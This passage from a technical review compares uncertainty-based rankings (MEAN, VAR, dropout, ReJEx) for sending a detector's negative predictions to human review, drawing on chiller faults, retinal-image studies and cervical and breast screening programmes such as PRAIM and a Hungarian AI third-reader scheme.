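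Dropout did slightly worse than bagging in the 2020 comparison. The dropout network's random passes all detected almost the same SL1 faults, so combining more passes had little effect.

### Fault types that are missing from training

A mild leak shares some symptoms with the severe leaks in the training data, but a detector may also encounter a type of fault it has never seen at any severity. Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested this case in *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, using the six chiller faults, 25 faults in air-handling units (which condition and circulate the air in a building), and faults in an electric power system.

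Cross-validation is the usual way to choose a model's settings. The developer trains on part of the development data, tests on the rest, and repeats this with different parts. The ordinary method splits the data at random, so every fault type appears on both sides, and the winning settings may work only for familiar faults. Stratification-aware cross-validation keeps whole fault types apart. For the chiller, it works as follows:

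1. Set aside one fault type, such as refrigerant leaks, for the final test.
2. Train on normal readings and four of the other five types, and test on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each of the five has been the unfamiliar type once.
4. Keep the settings that did best on the unfamiliar types.
5. Average the models from the different rounds into one ensemble.

This method missed fewer of the faults set aside for the final test than ordinary cross-validation did. Averaging the models in step 5 also worked better than training a new model on all the development data. Many fault types were easy to detect even without training examples, perhaps because they resembled faults in the training data. The researchers therefore concentrated on the hard ones: refrigerant leaks and condenser fouling in the chiller, and blocked air filters and cooling-coil valves that stuck or worked in reverse in the air-handling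 units.

On these hard cases, VAR left fewer missed faults than MEAN, the reverse of the result for mild faults. As in the main chiller study, the researchers flagged only negative predictions and simulated the review. They left explaining the reversal to future work.

One possible reason is that VAR flagged more readings. The researchers set the review cutoffs on familiar data, and an unfamiliar fault may raise the variance of many readings above the cutoff.

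VAR may also rank this kind of fault better. If one of five members relies on a sensor that responds to the new fault, and the other four rely on sensors that do not, the outputs might look like those of case B, with an average of 0.23. If a healthy chiller under an unusual load gets 0.25 from all five members, MEAN ranks it above the faulty chiller, whereas VAR ranks the faulty chiller higher.

An operator rarely knows whether the next missed fault will be a mild form of a familiar type or a new type. Splitting review time between the two rankings would cover both, but reviewers would get through less of each list.

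Evidence from rotating machinery also supports using ensembles for unfamiliar faults. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) compares several kinds of network on the CWRU dataset, a standard bearing-fault benchmark. The networks had to recognise unfamiliar data by comparing the entropy of their predictions with a threshold. Deep ensembles did better than a Bayesian neural network and a model called ConvLSTM-D under both methods of setting the threshold, and they made predictions faster. The amount of noise in the data affected how well the networks recognised unfamiliar cases.

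This benchmark measures how well a network separates familiar from unfamiliar data. It does not separately count faults that the network classified as normal, so it cannot show how many of them a reviewer would find. A mild form of a familiar fault might also resemble familiar data and stay below the entropy threshold.

### Rejecting predictions without any labels

Some operators have no labelled data, not even readings they know to be normal. For these operators, *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) introduces ReJEx, a rule for choosing which predictions to leave to a person. The operator only has to estimate γ, the share of cases that are anomalous. The detector then scores *n* unlabelled training cases and sets its threshold so that a share γ of the scores lies above it.

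A different training sample would have given a slightly different threshold. ReJEx estimates the probability *P* that a new case would count as positive under the threshold from another sample of *n* scores. If ψ is the share of training scores at or below the new score, then

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with *p* = (1 + *n*ψ)/(2 + *n*),

where the sum runs from *i* = *n*(1 − γ) + 1 to *n* and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*. In words, *P* is the probability that more than *n*(1 − γ) of the other scores fall at or below the new one.

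When *P* is close to 0 or 1, the prediction hardly depends on the sample, and ReJEx accepts it. ReJEx rejects the prediction and leaves the decision to a person when *P* is between e^(−*T*) and 1 − e^(−*T*), where *T* is at least 4. With *T* = 4, this range is 1.8 to 98.2 per cent.

For example, with 1,000 training cases and γ = 5 per cent, ReJEx rejects cases that score between about the 93.5th and 96.4th percentiles of the training data. These make up about 2.9 per cent of all cases, and roughly half are positives. Where people already inspect every positive, only the rejected negatives add to their work, and MEAN would rank those same negatives highest.

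With 10,000 training cases, the share that ReJEx rejects falls to about 0.9 per cent. More data locate the threshold more precisely, but mild faults remain just as close to normal readings. In both examples, a mild fault that scores higher than 80 per cent of the training data counts as a confident negative, so no one reviews it.

Perini and Davis chose to reject cases near the threshold rather than unfamiliar ones, because anomalies are often unfamiliar and a person would have to decide nearly all of them. In tests on benchmark data, their method, ReJEx, did better than several rules based on other unsupervised measures of confidence. They assume that a person handles the rejected cases and represent that work as a fixed cost per case.

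An operator can estimate the number of rejections from the training scores alone, which helps with planning the work. Perini and Davis also derive an upper limit on the expected cost per case:

min(γ, *A*) · *c*ₘ + (1 − *B*) · *c*ₐ + (*B* − *A*) · *c*ᵣ.

Here *c*ₘ, *c*ₐ and *c*ᵣ are the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a rejection. *A* is the estimated share of cases that ReJEx accepts as normal, *B* − *A* is the share it rejects, and 1 − *B* is the share it accepts as anomalous. In the example with 1,000 training cases, the limit is 0.05*c*ₘ + 0.036*c*ₐ + 0.029*c*ᵣ. Anomalies make up 5 per cent of all cases, so the first term covers the cost of missing all of them.

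## Evidence from retinal images

The main retinal collection holds photographs of tens of thousands of people, whereas the chiller readings all came from one machine. Several research groups have used the collection to test how well a detector performs when doctors take over its uncertain predictions, both positive and negative. Tan and colleagues came closer to this report's question by sending only the uncertain negatives for extra review and counting the cases of missed disease among them.

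### Referring uncertain positives and negatives

In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* (2017), Leibig, Allken and colleagues trained dropout networks on 35,126 Kaggle photographs and tested them on another 53,576. They based each prediction on the average output over many dropout passes and used the standard deviation of those outputs as the uncertainty score, which ranks images exactly as VAR does. They set aside the most uncertain images for a doctor and measured performance on the rest.

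The main measure was the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, so 50 per cent is chance. One network was built to detect any retinopathy (SL1 and above) and another to detect referable disease (SL2 and above). The researchers also tested both networks on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 images with a four-level scale.

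| Test images | Disease to detect | AUC, none referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | any | 88.9% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Kaggle | referable | 92.7% | 93.8% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Messidor | any | 93.6% | 94.8% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| Messidor | referable | 95.5% | 96.5% | 97.3% | 97.8% |

When the network that detected any retinopathy referred the 20 per cent of images with the most uncertain predictions, it classified at least 90 per cent of the remaining images correctly, compared with about 87 per cent when the researchers removed images at random.

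The most uncertain images came mainly from the grades on either side of the cutoff, which for referable disease are SL1 and SL2. Further down the list, at a standard deviation of about 0.1, the mix of grades already resembled that of the whole collection, even though the network referred less than a quarter of the images at that point. A short review list is therefore much better than a long one at targeting early disease.

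Leibig and colleagues also compared the spread of the outputs with the entropy of their average (the ENTROPY score), and the two performed about equally well. Averaging over the random passes mattered more than the choice between these scores. When they switched dropout off and used the entropy of the single output, referring up to about 30 per cent of the images in the task of detecting any retinopathy gave a lower AUC than referring images at random.

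None of these measures shows missed disease separately, because the doctor also receives uncertain positives. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, describes a similar experiment by Laves and colleagues on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The standard deviation was higher for false positives than for true positives. This difference helps a clinic find false alarms, but the comparison doesn't include negative predictions.

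### Photographs from another country

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended an earlier benchmark, *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), to twelve methods and to images unlike the training data. The team trained the networks on the American Kaggle photographs to detect referable disease. They tested them on 42,670 more photographs from the same source and 2,929 from APTOS, an Indian collection with different patients, different cameras and noisier images. They used entropy as the uncertainty score and also referred both positive and negative predictions.

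| Method | Test images | AUC, none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred | Accuracy, none referred | 50% referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | American | 91.4% | 95.3% | 97.4% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Deep ensemble of three | American | 90.3% | 91.7% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Dropout | Indian | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble of three | Indian | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |

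Nine of the twelve methods had a lower AUC after referring half of the Indian images than before any referral. A developer who checked only the AUC before referral would have expected the system to work well in India, because it was higher on the Indian images than on the American ones. Much of the drop in performance was not visible in accuracy. For dropout, accuracy rose slightly while the AUC fell by almost 29 percentage points.

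For the images the detector kept, the share of diseased images found multiplied by the share of healthy images cleared cannot exceed the AUC, because a diseased image called positive always scores above a healthy image called negative. With an AUC of 65.3 per cent, at least one of those shares must be 81 per cent or lower, even though accuracy was 88.2 per cent. The averages are not enough to tell whether the dropout network mostly missed disease or mostly raised false alarms.

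Band and colleagues also ran the reverse of the early-disease problem, training networks on grades SL0 to SL2 and testing them on 3,524 images of severe and proliferative disease. All of these images were referable, so every error was a missed case. The networks classified the unfamiliar severe cases well, and referring uncertain cases to human review made them more accurate. Networks with dropout missed no cases among the images they kept once they had referred about half, while an ordinary network had to refer nearly 20 percentage points more to achieve the same. A detector trained on moderate disease can evidently recognise severe disease, which shows many of the same signs more strongly, but training on severe disease and testing on early disease is harder.

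When a model is uncertain about an image, screeners can take another photograph before sending the case to a doctor. *Model Confidence-Guided Multi-Image Fusion of Fundus Images for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2026) combines several photographs of the retina and uses low confidence to prompt a new one during screening. Retakes should help more with blur than with early lesions, which are faint even in a sharp photograph.

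### Reviewing only the uncertain negatives

Tan and colleagues developed detectors of referable disease on 58,125 of the Kaggle images and tested them on the other 30,577 and on 1,748 images from Messidor-2. They compared ensembles of ten networks, which differed in architecture and training, against 50 passes of dropout and against 50 passes of test-time augmentation. The table below covers the Kaggle test at a nominal review share of 5 per cent, with a fifth of the early-disease images kept for development (ρ = 0.2). The researchers averaged over several ensembles of each type, so the original counts include fractions.

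| Ensemble | Score | Negatives flagged | Missed disease among them | False-negative precision | Reported fall in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed networks | MEAN | 2,285 | 820 | 36% | 29% |
| Mixed networks | VAR | 2,162 | 670 | 31% | 26% |
| Test-time augmentation | MEAN | 2,044 | 628 | 31% | 2.0% |
| Test-time augmentation | VAR | 2,054 | 384 | 19% | 1.0% |
| Dropout | MEAN | 2,404 | 469 | 19% | 1.3% |
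| Dropout | VAR | 1,285 | 103 | 8% | 0.3% |

A reviewer would read about 2.8 images for each missed case with the mixed ensemble and MEAN, compared with more than 12 with dropout and VAR.

The researchers also looked at the grades of the most uncertain images among both positive and negative predictions. SL1 and SL2 make up about 22 per cent of the collection. Among the 5 per cent of images that MEAN ranked highest, these two grades made up 91 per cent for the mixed ensemble, 73 per cent for test-time augmentation, 62 per cent for dropout and 32 per cent for a single network. Most of the single network's uncertain images were of healthy eyes. This is good evidence for combining different networks, and it does not depend on the counts of misses, some of which conflict.

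### Conflicts between the reported numbers

Tan and colleagues describe the best result as "a 29.08% decrease (1918 people)", but 1,918 is the number of misses that remain after review. The percentage implies that the mixed ensemble missed about 2,705 referable images before review, so the decrease was 787. These figures count images rather than people, because the collection includes both eyes of each patient.

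Jin gives the number of test images in each grade, and about 7,700 of the images are referable. The ensemble therefore labelled 35 per cent of the referable images "normal" on its own. In the best case, the extra review would have reduced that to 25 per cent.

If reviewers correct every miss they receive, the number of missed cases among the flagged images should equal the decrease in total misses. The two numbers are close for the mixed ensemble, at 820 and 787, but not for the other two methods. With dropout and MEAN, one table lists 469 missed cases among the flagged images, while another shows total misses falling by only 59, from about 4,514 to 4,455. With test-time augmentation, the figures are 628 and 74.

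The smaller number for dropout, a fall of 59 misses, is hard to believe. If the network really missed 4,514 referable images, at least 16 per cent of its negatives were wrong, and 2,404 negatives picked at random would have included about 400 misses. A fall of 59 would therefore mean that MEAN ranked the images far worse than chance. If the larger number is right, review cut the misses by about 10 per cent for dropout and 17 per cent for test-time augmentation. Dropout would still look weak, since a precision of 19 per cent is barely above the 16 per cent expected from random selection, and the 8 per cent for VAR is well below it.

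The baseline of 4,514 may be wrong, because it conflicts with the statement that every dropout model reached an AUC above 98 per cent on the test sets. At the 15 per cent setting, MEAN flagged 5,682 dropout negatives, of which 865 were missed cases and 4,817 were images without referable disease, or 21 per cent of all such test images. If the baseline is right, those 865 cases and the ones dropout had already called positive make up only 53 per cent of the referable images. The other 47 per cent score below the 4,817 non-referable images, so at least 10 per cent of all pairs of one referable and one non-referable image are in the wrong order (0.47 × 0.21), and the AUC cannot exceed 90 per cent. Either dropout missed far fewer cases than the table of remaining misses implies, or the 98 per cent refers to images with less early disease.

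The Messidor-2 tables conflict even for the mixed ensemble. At ρ = 1.0 and the 5 per cent setting, MEAN found 88 missed cases, but the reported number of misses fell by only about 9. At ρ = 0.2 the figures are closer, with 68 missed cases found and a drop of 59 in reported misses.

In both sets of tables, the mixed ensemble did better than the other two on the Kaggle images, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Dropout's weakness may not be general. In Band and colleagues' benchmark, dropout was the best single-network method on the American images, both with no referral and at both referral shares. However, they measured accuracy and AUC on the retained images, not the misses among flagged negatives.

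All of these reductions would be smaller if reviewers also missed some disease. If reviewers recognised only 80 per cent of the missed disease in the images they checked, the mixed ensemble's 820 corrections would fall to 656, and misses would fall by about 24 per cent.

### Why a 5 per cent setting flags more than 5 per cent

The mixed ensemble called about 5,000 referable images positive, which leaves at most 25,600 test images that it called negative. MEAN flagged 2,285 of these, or at least about 9 per cent. At ρ = 1.0, with all the early-disease images kept for development, MEAN flagged 1,572, or at least 6 per cent.

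A cutoff set on data with little early disease could explain the rise. Early cases tend to rank near the top for uncertainty, so if developers leave most of them out, the top 5 per cent of the development negatives includes more images that look healthy, and the cutoff falls. More test images then exceed it, even among those without referable disease. The number of images without referable disease above the cutoff increased from about 980 at ρ = 1.0 to about 1,470 at ρ = 0.2.

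The way the researchers divided the images makes the mismatch worse. By Jin's counts, they put about 30 per cent of the healthy and severe images in the test set, but half of the early-disease images. SL1 and SL2 account for 32 per cent of the test images, compared with 17 per cent of the development images at ρ = 1.0 and 4 per cent at ρ = 0.2. Referable disease is also more common in the test set than in the full collection, at about 25 per cent compared with 19 per cent. In an ordinary sample from the same collection, a reviewer would probably find fewer missed cases per 100 flagged images.

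Other settings fit this explanation only in part. At 1 per cent, the number flagged nearly doubles, from 297 at ρ = 1.0 to 581 at ρ = 0.2. At 15 per cent it barely changes, from 5,303 to 5,169, although a lower cutoff should still flag more images. The networks also differ between settings, because they trained on different amounts of early disease. They had also trained on many of the development images used to set the cutoff, which could make them more confident on those images than on new ones. That would push the share flagged above 5 per cent at every ρ. Setting the cutoff on separate images with a realistic share of early disease would remove both problems.

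The table below extends the earlier comparison of MEAN and VAR at equal review loads to the other values of ρ, again for the mixed ensemble at the 5 per cent setting. The fifth column gives values interpolated between MEAN's results at 2 and 5 per cent.

| ρ | Flagged by MEAN | Flagged by VAR | Misses found by VAR | Misses found by MEAN at VAR's load | MEAN's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,285 | 2,162 | 670 | 783 | 17% |
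| 0.4 | 2,341 | 2,089 | 620 | 743 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 2,101 | 1,705 | 490 | 632 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 1,838 | 1,461 | 367 | 493 | 34% |
| 1.0 | 1,572 | 1,159 | 307 | 454 | 48% |

MEAN leads throughout, but its lead shrinks steadily as the development data include fewer early-disease images. This would be expected if disagreement adds information when most members have never learned to recognize mild cases. The support is weak, however, because dropout and test-time augmentation show no such trend, and at ρ = 0.2 the networks had still been trained on more than 1,900 early-disease images.

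### When accuracy hides missed disease

A newer study sets uncertain images aside altogether. Lin (2025), in *Selective Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with Accuracy-Weighted Deep Ensembles and Entropy-Guided Abstention*, trained seven networks of different designs on about 26,000 photographs and tested them on about 5,000. Any retinopathy counts as disease, so a missed SL1 image is an error here, unlike in the work of Tan and colleagues. The method has three steps:

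1. Each network outputs a probability of disease.
2. The ensemble averages the seven probabilities, giving each network a weight equal to its validation accuracy divided by the sum of all seven accuracies.
3. The system computes the entropy of that average. If the entropy is above a cutoff, the system discards the image or flags it for a doctor.

Without abstention, the ensemble classified 93.70 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 90.88 per cent for the best single network. The weights added very little, since standard voting reached 93.59 per cent, a difference of five or six images in 5,000. The seven networks' test accuracies ranged from 81 to 91 per cent, so weights proportional to them would range only from 13.5 to 15.1 per cent, close to the 14.3 per cent that equal weighting gives each network.

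Lin also tried the standard deviation of the seven outputs as the uncertainty score. The entropy of the weighted average separated right from wrong predictions better than the standard deviation did, just as MEAN did better than VAR in other experiments.

With abstention, the highest accuracy was 99.44 per cent. The abstract does not give the share of images set aside, and without it this figure means little, since a system can usually raise its accuracy by keeping only the easiest cases. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, Lin's cutoff of 0.38 sets aside images with an average predicted probability of disease between about 0.13 and 0.87. An early case with an average of 0.10 would be retained and labelled "no disease".

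Accuracy counts missed diseases and false alarms equally, even when the number of images set aside is known. Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 images, 200 of them diseased, and makes 40 false alarms and 40 misses. Two uncertainty scores each set aside 100 of these images.

| | No abstention | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images retained | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms retained | 40 | 4 | 36 |
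| Misses retained | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Accuracy on retained images | 92.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

Scores A and B have identical accuracy, but score A leaves 36 patients with undetected disease, while score B leaves 4. Score A removes nearly all the false alarms. This gives almost no benefit in a programme where people already read every positive, because those readers would have caught the false alarms anyway.

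Precision and recall normally separate the two kinds of error, with recall being the share of diseased images that the detector finds. But in Lin's results, recall equals accuracy to four decimal places for all seven single networks. Averaging the separate recalls for the healthy and diseased groups in proportion to group size always gives this result. If Lin calculated recall this way, the recall figures contain no more information about missed disease than accuracy does. To choose between scores like A and B, a clinic would need to know how many of the retained images were diseased and how many of those the ensemble called healthy.

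## Second looks at negatives in medical screening programmes

The retinal experiments only simulated human review. In working programmes, cytologists and radiologists have taken second looks at negatives for decades, and some programmes have counted what those reviews found. The programmes differ in who makes the first negative call, how they choose cases for another look, and who looks again. Where a machine chooses the cases, it uses a suspicion score, which rises with the likelihood of disease. None of the machines described here measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree.

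Ranking a detector's own negatives by its suspicion score only lowers its threshold, as with MEAN. But in many screening programmes a person makes the first decision, and a machine scores the same slide or X-ray separately. Even an ordinary anomaly score can then identify a case that the person overlooked.

### Cervical smears

A cytotechnologist searches the thousands of cells in a cervical smear under a microscope for the few that may be abnormal. In the United States, this person decides first whether a smear is negative. A federal rule (eCFR) then requires a supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist to re-examine at least 10 per cent of the negative cases before the laboratory reports their results. The laboratory selects these cases at random, without using a score, and must include some from patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer.

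The 10 per cent review is partly a check on the staff, and supervisors use its results when they set the number of slides each person may read in a day. When a patient turns out to have a high-grade lesion, the kind most likely to become cancer, the laboratory must also review all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has.

A random tenth of the negatives contains only about a tenth of the misses, and misses are rare. The CDC, the US public health agency, cites a laboratory that rescreened 3,962 smears, some chosen at random and some because the patients were at high risk, and found errors in 0.28 per cent, or about 1 in 360. The error rate was much higher in another entry on the same list, which covers 123 earlier smears from 20 women who had at least three negative results before a diagnosis of high-grade disease or cancer. Reviewers found errors in 22.7 to 66.7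 per cent of those, depending on whether they counted only definite lesions or also atypical cells and unsatisfactory smears. Laboratories therefore had good reason to look for a better way than random selection to choose which negatives to rescreen.

AutoPap 300 QC, a machine made by NeoPath, selected negative Pap smears for people to review again. According to In Vivo (1996), a trade magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in September 1995 to replace the random part of this review, and the agency that oversaw laboratory rules accepted this use the following March. People still screened every slide first. AutoPap then scored each negative for how likely it was to be abnormal, and people rescreened roughly the top-scoring tenth. The number of slides to review stayed about the same, but the machine could check every negative, which *Improved quality-control detection of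 false-negative Pap smears* (1999) presents as its practical advantage.

AutoPap's top tenth of scores included 81 per cent of 202 archived slides with high-grade lesions, 54 per cent of 410 with low-grade lesions and 38 per cent of 205 with atypical cells of uncertain meaning. A random tenth would include about 10 per cent of each. Like the chiller and retinal detectors, AutoPap was weakest on the mildest changes. Abnormal slides that a person has already missed may be harder to detect than these archived slides, because their abnormal cells may be fewer or fainter. In routine use on 18,592 negatives, one laboratory found 38 missed abnormalities with AutoPap. If the machine flagged a tenth of those slides, reviewers found one miss in about every 49 they read.

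PAPNET scanned a slide, used a neural network to rank images of its cells, and stored the 128 most suspicious for a cytologist to view on a monitor. Its score determined which cells the cytologist viewed on each slide, and every patient with a negative smear got a second look. Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, described nine months of its use at a Sydney laboratory. The slides were scanned in Hong Kong, and the laboratory received the images on tape or disk. If a cytologist saw a suspicious cell on the monitor, someone checked the original slide under a microscope.

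Of 54,658 smears that people had called normal, the laboratory reclassified 266 as abnormal, or about 1 in 205. Most were low-grade lesions. Biopsies confirmed 22 high-grade lesions, 15 in smears that the laboratory had graded as high-grade on the second look and 7 in smears it had graded lower. A cytologist could review 126 slides a day with PAPNET, compared with 42 by hand. At 126 slides a day, the second look took about 430 working days, or 20 days for each confirmed high-grade lesion, not counting most of the later checks by senior staff.

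The second look missed some abnormalities too. Farnsworth and colleagues also sent 1,022 smears with known abnormalities through PAPNET, and cytologists who did not know the first result called 112 of them normal. All 112 were low-grade lesions or atypical cells. The second look found all 124 high-grade lesions and cancers again.

An American test had less success. According to Chang and Blank's summary, PAPNET rescreening found only 11 smears with abnormal cells that people had missed, none of them premalignant, at a cost of $40 a case. *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening* reports that a 1999 assessment for a US health agency could not meet its aims because it found too little high-quality research. French's *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* summarises a later randomised trial that tested PAPNET as the first reader rather than as a check on negatives. PAPNET readings gave four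 more true positives and two more false positives than manual ones, a difference that chance could explain.

### Eye screening

In diabetic eye screening, software can make the first negative call. Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021) compared the program EyeArt with human graders on 30,405 screening episodes from three English programmes. EyeArt flagged 95.7 per cent of the episodes that people had graded as needing referral or as unreadable, including all those with the more severe grades of retinopathy. It called 54 per cent of the others negative. If a programme accepted EyeArt's negatives without human grading, its graders would have about half as much work, but nobody would catch the 4.3 per cent of referable or unreadable episodes that EyeArt missed.

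Scotland's national programme already uses software to do the first sort of images into disease and no disease. The software scores each image for suspicion of disease, and human graders read the images it flags or cannot assess. Images it classes as negative normally get no second look. Tan and colleagues use this arrangement as their baseline.

### Confident negatives and a safety net in German mammography

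In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read four X-rays from each woman aged 50 to 69. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. A negative call by one radiologist already gets a second look from the other.

Christian Leibig, who led the 2017 study of dropout on retinal images, later worked on a scheme for this programme called decision referral. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, write of quantifying uncertainty, but their system uses a malignancy score between 0 and 1 and two thresholds:

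1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system labels the examination normal.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system treats it as suspicious. This is the "safety net".
3. If the score falls between the two, a radiologist decides without seeing the system's output.

"Confident" therefore means only that the score is very low or very high. An examination with a low enough combined score from an ensemble would count as confidently normal even if the ensemble's members disagreed widely about it.

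The researchers simulated the scheme on past examinations (2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations) from two screening sites that had contributed no training data. They set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of cancers in separate validation data scored above it. In the table, that share varies while the safety net stays at one setting.

| Cancers above the lower threshold in validation | Normal examinations the system settled | Sensitivity | Specificity |
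|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |

At the 97 per cent setting, the researchers' main example, the system would wrongly label some cancers normal, but its safety net would catch a larger number that a single radiologist had missed. When the same network decided every case alone, it did worse than the radiologists, with a sensitivity of 84.6 per cent and a specificity of 91.3 per cent. Raising the setting from 97 to 99 per cent finds only slightly more cancers and leaves radiologists with many more normal examinations to read.

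The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident decision. It also included only cancers that the programme had found at screening. Cancers that both radiologists had missed were not in the data, so the simulation could not test whether the system would find them or call them normal. The sensitivities therefore show the share of cancers found by two radiologists that one radiologist would find, with or without the system's help.

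### The PRAIM study

The German programme then used a commercial version of this system, made by the Berlin company Vara, which had also funded the simulation. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of this use, known as the PRAIM study, in 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Both parts of the system select mammograms by level of suspicion, but they lead to very different kinds of second look.

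The system made the first negative call by labelling the examinations it scored as least suspicious "normal", and radiologists then read them all. In the group of 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the system, 154,891 examinations had the label. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers being found. At an average of 39 seconds each, reading all the labelled examinations once would take about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours for each cancer found. Radiologists may have missed other cancers among them, since they read these examinations quickly and knew that the system had labelled them normal.

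With the safety net, the radiologist who makes the first negative call also takes the second look. The system showed an alert only after the radiologist had called a highly suspicious examination normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and the detection of 204 cancers, 142 of them invasive. Eisemann's team write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be too strong, because a second radiologist also read each examination and might have flagged some of the cancers.

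The researchers estimate that, across the programme, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, there would have been 56.7 per cent fewer readings and 15.0 per cent fewer recalls than in ordinary screening, while detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher. On these figures, the second look at machine negatives took far more readings than the second look at human negatives and found far fewer cancers.

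PRAIM was observational, so its two groups may not be comparable. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the system, and they could see the "normal" label before choosing. Some read the labelled examinations in Vara's software and then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The researchers had to replace their original analysis with one that weighted cases by how likely each was to be in either group. As a check, they looked for an effect where only a placebo differed and found one of 0.8 per cent, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent. That interval is too wide to rule out a bias that explains much of the 17.6 per cent difference.

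Of the extra cancers found, one per 1,000 women, about 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Screening with the system found fewer grade 3 invasive cancers, the most aggressive kind, at 0.6 per 1,000 women compared with 0.8 without it.

### An additional reader in Hungary

A Hungarian screening service used a machine to check negatives on which its radiologists had already agreed, or which an arbitrator had settled. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023), Ng, Oberije and colleagues, some of them from the system's maker Kheiron, describe the steps:

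1. Two radiologists read each examination without help from the machine, and an arbitrator decides if they disagree.
2. If the decision is not to recall the woman, the machine's result comes into play. The machine flags the case if its malignancy score is above a threshold.
3. Another experienced radiologist reviews each flagged case, with the suspicious areas marked, and decides whether to recall her after all.

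This comes closest to the scheme of Tan and colleagues, except that people made the first negative call. The machine is even an ensemble of networks with different designs, but its makers combine the outputs into one score and compare that with the threshold. They don't use the spread of the outputs to choose cases.

The service first tested the process on 3,746 examinations at one site. It extended the trial to four sites and 9,112 examinations, including those from the first phase, and then used the process routinely for another 15,953. Across the two later phases, the machine flagged 2,210 negatives. The reviewers recalled 70 women, 24 of whom had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by about 7 per cent and the share of women recalled by 0.28 percentage points.

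Ng and colleagues also calculated that a stricter threshold would have flagged only 731 negatives and still led to 21 of the 24 cancers. The count is exact because the stricter threshold flags a subset of the same cases. Reviewers found only three cancers in the other 1,479 cases. This is strong evidence that the score ranks missed cancers well, and it shows how quickly the number of cancers found per review falls as reviewers go down the list.

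| Second look | Who called the case normal first | Cases looked at again | Cancers found | Looks per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM safety net | one radiologist | 2,233 | 204 | 11 |
| Hungary, stricter threshold | two radiologists or an arbitrator | 731 | 21 | 35 |
| Hungary, thresholds in use | two radiologists or an arbitrator | 2,210 | 24 | 92 |
| PRAIM "normal" label | machine | 154,891 | 20 | 7,745 |

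The PRAIM safety net had the advantage of coming after one reading, when more missed cancers remain to be found than after two. Some of the cancers in the first row might have reached a consensus conference without it. The safety net also applied to a smaller share of examinations than either Hungarian threshold.

The Hungarian evaluation was not randomised, but it did not need a separate control group to count the extra cancers, because each woman had a final decision from ordinary double reading before any extra recall. Unlike in PRAIM, the count does not depend on which women ended up in which group. The results come from a single institution, and they do not show how many of the 24 extra cancers would have caused symptoms before the next screening.

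In ScreenTrustCAD, another study of AI as a third reader, an examination that the AI scored above a fixed level went straight to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists could not see the AI's results during their own readings. Eisemann and her co-authors cite the study for its finding that one radiologist plus the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4 per cent fewer recalls.

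### The MASAI trial

The randomised evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public screening programme. It assigned women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with the help of a program called Transpara, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist reads examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also supports the radiologists during the reading.

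A single radiologist therefore makes the first call in every case, and a second radiologist reads only the cases with the highest suspicion scores. Most women no longer get the second look that ordinary double reading would give them. The second radiologist reads the high-scoring cases whatever the first one decides, whereas the Hungarian process starts only after a negative call.

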